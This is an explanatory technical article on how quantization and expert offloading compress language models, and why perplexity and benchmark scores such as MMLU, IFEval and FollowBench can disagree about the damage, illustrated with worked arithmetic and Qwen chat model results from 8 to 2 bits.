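# How quantization and other compression change language model benchmark scores, and why perplexity and instruction-following scores can disagree

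## How quantization and expert offloading work

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. It is the most common way to fit a large language model onto a graphics card, laptop or phone with too little memory for the original. The compressed model is an approximation, so researchers compare it with the uncompressed 16-bit baseline. They mainly use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, and benchmarks, which score its answers to questions or instructions. These measures often disagree. A compressed model can predict text almost as well as the baseline but write much worse answers, or predict text worse but keep its benchmark scores. The disagreement comes partly from the tests and partly from how compression changes the numbers inside the model.

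### Weights, activations and memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with the smallest possible case, multiplying an input of 2.0 by a weight of 0.5 to get an output of 1.0. Real models arrange billions of such multiplications in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each text the model processes.

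Models usually come with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion weights and so takes 159.4GB, and Rose says it is not a big model by current standards. GPT-3, with 175 billion, takes 350GB, which *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares with the 192GB on one of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre cards. The card must also hold stored results for the text so far. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) puts these at about 9GB for 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in OPT-175B, an open model of GPT-3's size. OPT-175B needed five 80GB cards at 16 bits, but only one at 3 bits, which shrank its weights to about 63GB.

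Memory also limits speed. A model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights again for each one. Lin and colleagues found that on a consumer graphics card, this fetching was the bottleneck, not the arithmetic, and that weights made up far more of the traffic than activations did. Smaller weights therefore let a model generate text faster. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, generated 29 tokens per second at 16 bits per weight and 72 at about 4.9 bits. Reading a prompt got slightly slower, dropping from 923 tokens per second to 822. The program processes a prompt's tokens together, so each fetched weight is used for many of them and shrinking the weights saves less time.

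### Rounding with a scale and a zero point

The basic scheme, uniform quantization, replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2^b values to choose from: 4 at 2 bits, 16 at 4 bits, 256 at 8 bits. Two more numbers fix where those values lie. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero point z is the place where a weight of exactly 0 would fall on the integer grid. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate*, give the formulas for a set of weights w:

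s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

z = −min / s

q = round(w / s + z), clipped to the range from 0 to 2^b − 1

restored weight = s × (q − z)

The file stores the integers q, along with s and z, and the program uses them to rebuild approximate weights when it runs the model. For example, the four weights −0.9, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 have a range of 1.5. Two bits allow four values with three steps between them, so s is 0.5 and z is 1.8. The allowed values are −0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6.

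| Original weight | w / s + z | Stored integer q | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.6 |

Only −0.2 changes, to −0.4. Rounding can move a weight by at most half a step, which is 0.25 here, and more bits make the steps smaller. At 4 bits the step would be 0.1, and all four weights would happen to stay exactly the same. More bits generally reduce the rounding error. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation, in which the variance of the error is the squared step size divided by 12, so each extra bit cuts the variance to about a quarter.

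Small differences between schemes that are both called "2-bit quantization" can matter a good deal. In Kurt's general formula, the zero point is an integer. Rounding the example's zero point from 1.8 to 2 shifts the allowed values to −1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Every weight now changes, and −0.2 and 0.1 both become 0.

### Groups, and why "2-bit" takes more than 2 bits

A weight matrix has millions of entries, and a single scale fits them poorly. Suppose a fifth weight of 3.6 joins the four above. The step grows to 1.5 and the allowed values become −0.9, 0.6, 2.1 and 3.6, so −0.2 rounds to −0.9 and 0.1 rounds to 0.6. To limit this error, quantization programs split each matrix into groups of consecutive weights and give each group its own scale and zero point. Kim and colleagues use groups of 128 weights at 4 bits, 64 at 3 bits and 32 at 2 bits, because coarser grids need a closer fit.

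The scales and zero points also take up space. In their 2-bit experiments, Frantar and colleagues stored a 16-bit scale and a 2-bit zero point for each group of weights. With groups of 32 weights, those 18 bits add 0.56 bits per weight, for a total of about 2.6. With groups of 128, the total was about 2.2. Kim and colleagues store both the scale and the zero point at 16 bits. By the same arithmetic, their 2-bit setting would take 3 bits per weight and their 3-bit setting 3.5, a difference of half a bit instead of a full bit.

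A format with fewer bits in its name does not always use less memory. *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models* (Badri and Shaji, November 2023) reported that Llama 2 70B needed 30.3GB of graphics memory with 2-bit weights in groups of 16, but 30.1GB with 3-bit weights in groups of 128, which also gave better perplexity. Storing the scales in 8 bits reduced the 2-bit version to 26.4GB. Bits per weight, counting everything in the file, is therefore a fairer basis for comparison than the number in a format's name.

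### Weights only, or activations too

The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. With W4A16, the program converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers just before multiplying, so the gain comes from moving less data, while the number of multiplications stays the same. W8A8 saves less memory but lets the hardware multiply 8-bit integers directly, which is faster when a server handles a lot of text at once.

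Activations are harder to round than weights. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) found outliers about 100 times larger than most other activation values. When one step size has to cover these outliers, most other values share only two or three of the 256 available levels, which is the problem of the fifth weight on a larger scale. Conveniently, the outliers stay in the same few channels (positions in the list of activations) whatever the token.

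### Post-training quantization and calibration text

Post-training quantization compresses a finished model without training it again. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in training so that the weights can adapt to it. This can give better results at very low bit counts, but it takes a lot of compute for models with billions of weights. With post-training quantization, Frantar and colleagues compressed a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one GPU. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) classify nearly 70% of the papers on quantizing language models since 2022 as post-training work.

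The formulas above use only the weights. Many post-training methods also run a sample of text, called the calibration text, through the model and record the activations, because the effect of a rounding error depends on the activation the weight multiplies. The shift from −0.2 to −0.4 changes a layer's output by 0.002 if the activation is 0.01, and by 2 if it is 10. With the recorded activations X, a method can look for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output ŴX close to the original WX, even if some individual weights end up further from their original values.

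The calibration samples are small. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total, from C4, a collection of web pages. Kim and colleagues took the same amount from the training part of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and then measured perplexity on the test part. A method that relies heavily on its sample may fit that sample's quirks. Lin and colleagues raised this objection to GPTQ, and Badri and Shaji cited calibration bias as one reason to use no calibration text. If the calibration text resembles the text of a perplexity test, the test could also miss damage that shows up elsewhere.

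### The methods by name

Seven names recur in the literature on compressed models:

- Round-to-nearest applies the formulas above and does nothing more, which makes it the usual point of comparison for other methods.
- GPTQ, from Frantar and colleagues, rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the columns still to come so that they compensate for the error.
- AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, finds the weights that meet the largest activations and scales them up before rounding, so that their relative error shrinks.
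- SmoothQuant, from Xiao and colleagues, makes W8A8 practical by dividing outlier activations by a factor and multiplying the matching weights by it.
- SpQR, which Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, introduced, keeps the most sensitive weights, about 1%, at 16 bits and stores the rest at 3 or 4 bits in very small groups whose scales it also quantizes.
- HQQ, from Badri and Shaji, uses no calibration text and instead tunes the zero points so that the restored weights lie close to the originals.
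- FP8 is an 8-bit number format whose values lie close together near zero and further apart towards the extremes, and which Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, defined in two variants, recommending the more finely spaced one for weights and activations.

GGUF, which readers will meet just as often, is llama.cpp's file format, and its types are storage layouts. Kurt describes two families. The older types, such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, cut the weights into blocks of 32 with one scale each; Q4_1 and Q5_1 add an offset. The newer K types, such as Q4_K_M, gather 256 weights into a super-block, divide it into smaller groups and usually quantize the groups' scales as well. The digit gives the nominal bits, and S, M or L at the end marks a small, medium or large variant. The names understate the size, as the measured figures for Llama 3.1 8B from llama.cpp's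 documentation show:

| GGUF type | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| IQ1_S | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| F16 (baseline) | 16.00 | 14.96 |

Q8_0 uses an extra half bit per weight because it stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights. The K types take up additional space because the tool by default stores some parts of the model in a larger type than the name indicates. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at roughly 4.5 bits per weight, but the actual file comes to 4.89. Two files of the same type can also differ in quality because llama.cpp can optionally use an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on some sample text. Its documentation highly recommends one, but the type's name does not indicate whether a file's maker used it.

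The same tool can prune a model. Pruning means removing weights, or whole layers, instead of storing them in fewer bits.

### Mixture of experts and expert offloading

In a "dense" model, every weight is used to process every token. In a mixture of experts, layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. A small gating function chooses which ones based on the current activations. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and runs two of them per token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the other six. Eliseev and Mazur (2023), in *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading*, report that the experts contain 45.1 billion of Mixtral's 46.7 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model takes 87GB, while the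 gaming computers they targeted have graphics cards with 11 to 16GB of memory.

Expert offloading keeps most experts in ordinary memory or on disk and copies them to the graphics card when the gating function selects them. *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the card permanently holds all the non-expert weights and also caches some experts. Older offloading schemes copied entire layers in turn, including experts the token did not need.

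Copying weights to the card is slow, and a mixture of experts makes it harder to start early. A dense model uses its layers in a fixed order, so a program can fetch the next layer while the current one is running. With experts, the program can't identify the ones it needs until the previous layer has finished. To reduce the wait, Eliseev and Mazur kept the most recently used experts on the card, two per layer on a 12GB card and four on a 16GB one, because nearby tokens often share experts. They also applied the next layer's gating function early, to the activations already available, and began copying the one or two experts it selected. A wrong guess adds a delay because the program then has to fetch the right expert.

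Offloading moves weights without rounding them. It tends to be combined with quantization because smaller experts copy faster and more of them fit in the cache. Eliseev and Mazur stored Mixtral's experts at 2 or 3 bits and its attention layers, which every token passes through, at 4 bits. Their 2-bit format used groups of 16 weights and took 2.6 bits per weight.

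## What perplexity and the benchmarks measure

A 2-bit Mixtral fits on a gaming graphics card, but you can't tell from its file size how well it still writes. Perplexity is the oldest way to measure this and takes the least compute, and papers on compression usually report it first.

### Perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity uses only one of those probabilities per position, the one for the token that the text actually contains. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

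perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. These average 1.15, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 3.16. Multiplying the four probabilities, taking the fourth root of the product (0.01) and inverting the result (0.316) gives the same number, because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need*). A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000.

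Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can stay the same when individual predictions change. If compression swapped the first two probabilities in the example, to 0.25 and 0.5, perplexity would remain 3.16. In a short text, though, one very bad prediction can raise perplexity sharply. If the fourth probability fell from 0.1 to 0.001, perplexity would rise to 10. In a test of 250,000 tokens, the same drop would change perplexity too little to show after rounding.

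Total perplexity also doesn't show which words caused a change. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, gave four small open models pairs of prompts built from sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The deciding words changed perplexity more than other words did, but they never accounted for the whole difference. In the tests of grammatical agreement, they explained at most half of it. Some of the rest came from uninformative tokens such as the final full stop.

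### Why perplexities of different models do not compare

Perplexity is an average per token, and models split text into tokens differently. If two models both give a sentence a total probability of 0.01, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 10 and 3.16, although they predict the sentence equally well. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual remedy of dividing the total log-probability by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. Compression papers rarely do this for perplexity, so a score of 6 for a Llama model and 8 for a Qwen model does not show which is better.

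Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model can see. Evaluators cut a long test text into windows, often of 2,048 tokens, and the model predicts each token only from the earlier part of its window. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who is introduced in a text and named again two paragraphs later. The name is easier to predict if the first mention is in the same window. Longer windows therefore tend to lower perplexity without any change to the model.

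The fair comparison is between a compressed model and its own baseline, using the same text, tokenizer and window. The ratio of their perplexities is more informative than the difference. A rise from 5 to 5.5 and a rise from 10 to 11 both mean that the average token became about 9% less probable.

### The three standard texts

WikiText-2 consists of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. Its test set has 60 articles containing 245,569 words and punctuation marks, with the original capitalization. Merity and colleagues replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with a marker for unknown words, which affects 2.6% of the text. A raw edition keeps the rare words, and evaluators of large models generally use that one. The articles are well edited, and most language models have seen Wikipedia in training, so a low perplexity partly reflects familiarity.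 A compressed model could still predict this text well but do worse on less polished or less familiar text.

C4 is a much larger collection of English web pages, which Google researchers filtered from a 2019 crawl. They removed duplicates, program code and lines that did not end in punctuation, but kept ordinary spelling and capitals. It covers more styles than Wikipedia and is more like most of the text that models train on. Papers score only a sample of it, so two C4 figures may come from different samples. C4 perplexity may also make methods that calibrate on C4, such as GPTQ, look better than they would on other text.

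The Penn Treebank (PTB) is unlike the other datasets. It contains newspaper text from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the version in general use dates from 2010, when language models used small vocabularies of whole words. Its makers put everything in lower case, removed most punctuation and replaced numbers with the letter N. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest, about one word in 21, with an unknown-word marker. A typical passage reads "the federal government has had to pump in $ N billion". Merity and colleagues called this unrealistic in 2016 and built WikiText partly for that reason.

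PTB's format is unfamiliar to a modern model, which learned from text with capitals, commas and rare names. The model has to infer from the first few lines that N replaces numbers and a marker replaces rare words, so its perplexity depends partly on how well it adapts to the format. When PTB perplexity rises more than WikiText-2 perplexity after compression, the model may have lost some of that ability to adapt rather than knowledge of English. PTB's test part is also the smallest of the three samples, at 82,431 words.

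### Six benchmarks at a glance

Benchmarks replace the running text with questions or instructions. The six that matter most for the cases ahead differ a good deal in size and in the score that a hopeless model would get:

| Benchmark | Items | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 questions | share with the right letter most probable | 25% |
| HellaSwag | about 10,000 questions | share with the right ending most probable per byte | 25% |
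| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 817 questions | share with the true answer most probable | roughly 20–25% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | the same 817 | share of probability on true answers | varies with the answer list |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, 160 turns | average grade from 1 to 10 | none; the lowest grade is 1 |
| IFEval | 541 prompts | share of instructions or prompts satisfied | none fixed, but above zero |
| FollowBench | 820 instructions | share of constraints or instructions satisfied | none fixed |

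The fewer questions a benchmark has, the larger a score change must be to stand out from noise. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy, that is 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, 1.7 on TruthfulQA's MC1 and 2.1 on IFEval's prompts. A baseline and its compressed version answer the same questions, so the gap between their scores depends only on the questions whose outcome changes, and it usually varies less than these figures suggest. Even so, a one-point drop on IFEval is a net loss of five or six prompts.

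### Multiple-choice tests

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect the questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. One question, in paraphrase, is what happens when the US central bank buys bonds on the secondary market. The correct answer is that the money supply grows, and the other options are that it shrinks, that it stays the same, or that the discount rate changes.

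An MMLU prompt normally contains five solved questions from the same subject, then the new question with its options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluation program compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The right letter counts equally with a probability of 97% or 30%, as long as each of the other three has less. Compression can therefore remove most of a model's confidence without changing its MMLU score. Some evaluators instead let the model reason in writing before it names a letter, and scores from the two procedures are not comparable. In 2020, untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each field would reach about 89.8%. Their paper gives the number of test questions as 14,079, while *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for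 Large Language Models* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists 14,042.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. The model reads the beginning of a video caption or how-to article and must choose among four continuations. For *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues had one language model write many wrong endings and kept those that a second model could not tell from human writing. People then removed the wrong endings that sounded plausible. In one item, reprinted in *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024), a man floats along as something pulls him on a water ski. In the four endings, he gets onto the ski and races away, goes through several speeds while trying to stay up, struggles a little while talking about it, or sits in a boat with three other people. The third ending is correct, though it looks less obvious than the human score of 95.6% would suggest.

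Here the program scores each whole ending by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Endings in the how-to articles average 41 tokens. A plain sum favours short endings, because every extra token makes the total more negative. The standard program for these tests, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, therefore also divides the sum by the ending's length in bytes. For example, a 20-byte ending with a log-probability of −10 scores higher on the raw sum than a 60-byte ending with −24, but the longer ending scores higher per byte, at −0.4 against −0.5. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that dividing by the number of tokens would make the score depend on the tokenizer again. Papers report accuracy based on the per-byte score as "acc_norm" or normalized accuracy, and it can differ from raw accuracy by several points.

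HellaSwag is closely related to perplexity, since the ending counted as the model's answer is the one with the lowest perplexity per byte. However, the score depends only on how the four endings rank. If compression makes all four less probable by the same factor per byte, perplexity rises but the HellaSwag score stays the same.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote them partly by trial and error against GPT-3, discarding the ones it consistently got right. One question concerns the effects of cracking your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 answered that it may lead to arthritis, which is a common belief and false. The original main task was to write an answer, which people then judged. Compression papers nearly always use the multiple-choice version, in which the program computes the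 probability P of each of several prepared answers. There are two ways to turn those into a score for a question:

MC1 = 1 if the one true answer on a short list has a higher P than every false answer, otherwise 0

MC2 = ΣP(true answers) / (ΣP(true answers) + ΣP(false answers))

The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Suppose the true answers to a question have probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, and the false ones 0.04 and 0.02. MC2 is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. MC1 uses only one true answer, and both are less probable than the false answer at 0.04, so MC1 is 0. MC2 can change gradually as probabilities shift, while MC1 changes only when the top answer does. An answer's probability P is the product of its token probabilities, so one short answer can outweigh several long ones in MC2.

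A model that gave every answer the same probability would get an MC2 score equal to the share of true answers on the list, for example 43% with three true and four false, so a badly damaged model can keep an MC2 score that looks respectable. It also matters whether a paper means MC1 or MC2 by "TruthfulQA". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports MC1 scores of 0.22 and 0.26 for the first two sizes of LLaMA, which is about chance level, whereas MC2 scores for later Llama models mostly lie between 40% and 65%. The answer key is also somewhat noisy. Two outside checkers disagreed with Lin, Hilton and Evans on 6 to 7% of the questions they saw, though some of those disagreements were probably the checkers' own mistakes.

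### Tests of written answers

MT-Bench comes from the same paper by Zheng and colleagues. It has ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. An AI judge, originally GPT-4, reads the conversation and grades each turn, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. Each category has only 20 grades, so changing one grade by two points shifts the category's score by 0.1.

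In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both preferred one of two answers, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. But agreement was closer to 70% when the two models were similar in quality, as a compressed model and its baseline usually are. The judge can also miss obvious errors, and different papers use different judges. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), for instance, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues expected scores given to single answers to fluctuate when the judge changes, so an MT-Bench score of 7.5 in one paper may not represent the same quality as a 7.5 in another.

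IFEval scores answers with a simple program instead of a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote prompts with 25 types of instruction that the program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword, an answer entirely in lower case or a ban on commas. In one prompt, paraphrased here, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so an answer with the wrong name passes, and so does a short piece of nonsense. This is why the chance level is above zero and why IFEval needs to be paired with a knowledge test.

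IFEval yields four accuracies. The instruction-level score is the share of instructions the model followed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. A model that follows two of the three instructions in a prompt scores two thirds on that prompt at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. Each score has a strict and a loose form. In the loose form, the program also checks versions of the answer without its first line, without its last line and without asterisks for bold type, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but an answer that broke a word limit can also pass. In November 2023, the same GPT-4 answers scored 76.9% at the strict prompt level and 85.4% at the loose instruction level. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the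 average of all four scores, which is one of several conventions.

FollowBench raises the difficulty one step at a time. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start with a plain request and add one constraint per level, up to five. A request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films from before 1990. Other constraints concern style, format, the user's situation or a pattern in given examples. Programs check the answers that have a definite solution. For the rest, GPT-4 acts as judge, with the whole sequence of requests in view so that it can identify each added constraint. With s equal to 1 for a satisfied constraint and 0 otherwise, the two main scores for m instructions of n constraints each are:

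hard satisfaction rate = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

soft satisfaction rate = (1/(m × n)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

If a model satisfies all three constraints in one instruction and two of three in another, its hard rate is 50% and its soft rate is 83%. A third score counts how many levels in a row the model completes without a failure, starting from the first. The best models of 2023 completed about three. Each level has 164 instructions, so one more failed instruction lowers that level's hard rate by 0.6 percentage points.

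### Old tests, still in use

Several of these tests no longer separate the best models. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the estimate for human experts, and averaged 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench. OpenAI reported that it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (2025), Lee, Park and colleagues called MMLU, HellaSwag and similar tests too easy for current models, and warned that recent models may have been trained on the questions. By 2026 the strongest models were also near the ceiling on IFEval. TruthfulQA scores stayed below the ceiling for longer. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Lee and colleagues tested, scored 65.4% on MC2 at 16 bits.

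Compression papers still report older benchmarks such as MMLU, partly because compression is meant to produce a smaller copy of a given model. This makes the copy's departure from the original more relevant than how either compares with the best models. The models that people compress for phones and single graphics cards are also less capable than the best models, so their scores have room to fall. In the same tests, Llama 3.2 1B scored 45.4% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.1%. A newer test may be too hard for these models. The 1B model scored 1.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on a scale where guessing gives 0, so compression could not lower its score much.

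In llama.cpp's figures, the 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B processed text about 30 times as fast as it generated it, so thousands of multiple-choice questions can take less time to run than a few hundred written answers. Using the same tests as earlier papers also lets researchers compare a new method directly with GPTQ and AWQ. However, even with considerable rounding error, a model may still answer easy questions as it did before and fail at harder tasks that these comparisons leave out.

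### Fixed text and free generation

Perplexity, MMLU, HellaSwag and both TruthfulQA scores use fixed-text scoring, in which a program records the probability the model assigns to text it didn't write. If the compressed model would have put a wrong word at position 10, the program records the low probability of the right word and then supplies the right word anyway. The model then predicts position 11 from correct text, so the error doesn't affect later predictions.

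MT-Bench, IFEval and FollowBench use free generation, so each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. One wrong word can lead to a wrong sentence, a false step in a calculation or a phrase that repeats until the program stops it. A strong model sometimes recovers, but the rest of its answer still differs from what it would have written without the error. In MT-Bench, an error in the first turn can also affect the second, because the second request often builds on the model's first answer.

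A rough calculation shows that compression can change many answers while barely changing perplexity. If compression cuts the right token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 at one token in a thousand and leaves all others alone, the average negative log-probability rises by 4.5/1,000, which moves a perplexity of 6.00 to 6.03. If the affected tokens are spread at random, about a quarter of all 300-token answers will contain at least one, and at that point the model will almost certainly write a different token.

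Free generation can also expose weaknesses in uncompressed models that fixed-text scores miss. Zheng and colleagues put the question about the central bank's bonds to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained for conversation, and to Vicuna-13B, a version trained on chats. Both answered correctly. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs, while LLaMA wrote nearly the same line about the money supply three times. In the same paper, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% on MMLU and 2.61 on MT-Bench. A smaller Vicuna, with 7 billion weights and only about 3,000 training conversations, scored lower on MMLU (37.3%) but higher on MT-Bench (5.95). Dutta and colleagues similarly warn that, for compressed models, accuracy based on the first token of an answer can be a poor proxy for performance on tasks that require long written answers.

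Perplexity can also get much worse while a model's answers stay the same. If compression lowered the probability of every right token from 0.8 to 0.6, perplexity would rise from 1.25 to 1.67, but a program that always picks the most probable token would still write the same answer.

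## Qwen chat models from 8 bits to 2, where perplexity mostly predicts the damage

The best evidence for perplexity as a guide comes from Jin and colleagues, who in 2024 compressed three chat models to between 8 and 2 bits and tested every version on ten benchmarks. They concluded that perplexity reliably indicates how well a quantized model performs on most of them. Their data support this for knowledge and reasoning tests, at least among versions of the same model. The instruction-following scores are too noisy to rank versions other than the most damaged ones.

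### The models and tests

Jin and colleagues tested Alibaba's first-generation Qwen chat models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights. They quantized each to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits with both GPTQ and SpQR, and to 8 bits with LLM.int8(), which keeps outliers at 16 bits. Counting the 16-bit baselines, that makes 30 models. For calibration, GPTQ and SpQR used 128 examples from two collections of instructions and answers, so the calibration text didn't resemble the perplexity tests.

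Five of the ten benchmarks measure accuracy: MMLU, C-Eval (its Chinese counterpart), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (MC1 version) and SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The other five cover translation, two kinds of news summary, social bias and instruction following (FollowBench). The perplexity figures below are averages over WikiText-2, C4 and PTB.

### Perplexity and accuracy in the 7B model

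Here are the 7B baseline and its 4-, 3- and 2-bit versions, in order of perplexity:

| Version of Qwen 7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 11.76 | 57.1 |
| SpQR, 4-bit | 11.98 | 56.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 12.31 | 54.9 |
| SpQR, 3-bit | 12.40 | 55.5 |
| SpQR, 2-bit | 13.77 | 53.2 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 15.10 | 51.4 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit | 84,397 | 16.5 |

The two columns give almost the same ranking. Only GPTQ at 4 bits and SpQR at 3 bits are out of order, and their perplexities differ by less than 1%. (The averages for SpQR at 4 and 3 bits come from rounded benchmark scores and could be off by 0.3 points.)

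Perplexity is also a better guide here than the number of bits in a version's name. SpQR at 2 bits did better than GPTQ at 3 bits on both measures, but the 2-bit version kept 11.3% of the 7B model's weights at 16 bits. Its weights therefore average about 3.6 bits, before adding the scales and the positions of the outliers. SpQR's "3-bit" version kept only 1.7% of the weights at 16 bits and averages 3.2 bits, so it holds less data than the 2-bit version. Neither SpQR version saved any memory in these tests, because the program stored the rounded weights in a high-precision format.

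Those outliers kept the 2-bit models working. When Jin and colleagues rounded every weight to 2 bits, still in groups of 16, WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 10.05 to 17.96 on the 7B model and from 7.94 to 140.22 on the 14B model. When they kept the outliers but used larger groups of 128, perplexity rose only to 10.58 and 8.16.

The model quantized to 2 bits with GPTQ wrote incoherent text and had a perplexity of 84,397, so either the perplexity or a single answer would show that it was broken. It scored 24% on MMLU and 23% on C-Eval, about chance level for four options, but only 2% on SNLI, where guessing among three answers would give 33%. On SNLI the model has to answer yes, no or maybe, and it had presumably stopped producing any of these words, which explains how its average could fall below chance.

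The damage also varied by benchmark, which the average doesn't show. With GPTQ at 3 bits, perplexity rose by 28%, and the model lost 12 points on GSM8K, 8.5 on C-Eval and 4.5 on MMLU, but only 2 on SNLI. Perplexity ranked the versions correctly but didn't show which abilities had suffered. Even at 4 bits, GPTQ's loss of 1.5 points on MMLU was statistically significant, although Jin and colleagues describe 4-bit performance as comparable to the baseline on most benchmarks.

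### Correlations across three sizes

Jin and colleagues calculated the correlation between perplexity and each benchmark score across twelve models, the GPTQ and SpQR versions at 4 and 3 bits in all three sizes. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fall in a straight line as perplexity rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They found −0.93 for C-Eval, −0.91 for GSM8K, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.86 for FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate, the share of instructions for which a model satisfies every constraint. The relationship was weaker for SNLI (−0.58) and for one of the summary scores (−0.22). The absolute correlations averaged 0.79 over 18 scores.

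That average looks better than it is because it ignores the signs of the correlations. On the bias benchmark's ambiguous questions, where a score closer to zero is better, the correlation was −0.77. Models with higher perplexity tended to score as less biased, so anyone using perplexity as a stand-in for quality would have tended to rank the models in the wrong order on this test.

Mixing model sizes is a bigger problem. Larger models have lower perplexity and higher scores with or without quantization. The three baselines alone have perplexities of 11.76, 9.84 and 8.52 and hard satisfaction rates of 40%, 47% and 53%, so they lie close to a straight line. The twelve models would therefore show a strong correlation between perplexity and score even if perplexity did not predict how the four versions of any one size ranked.

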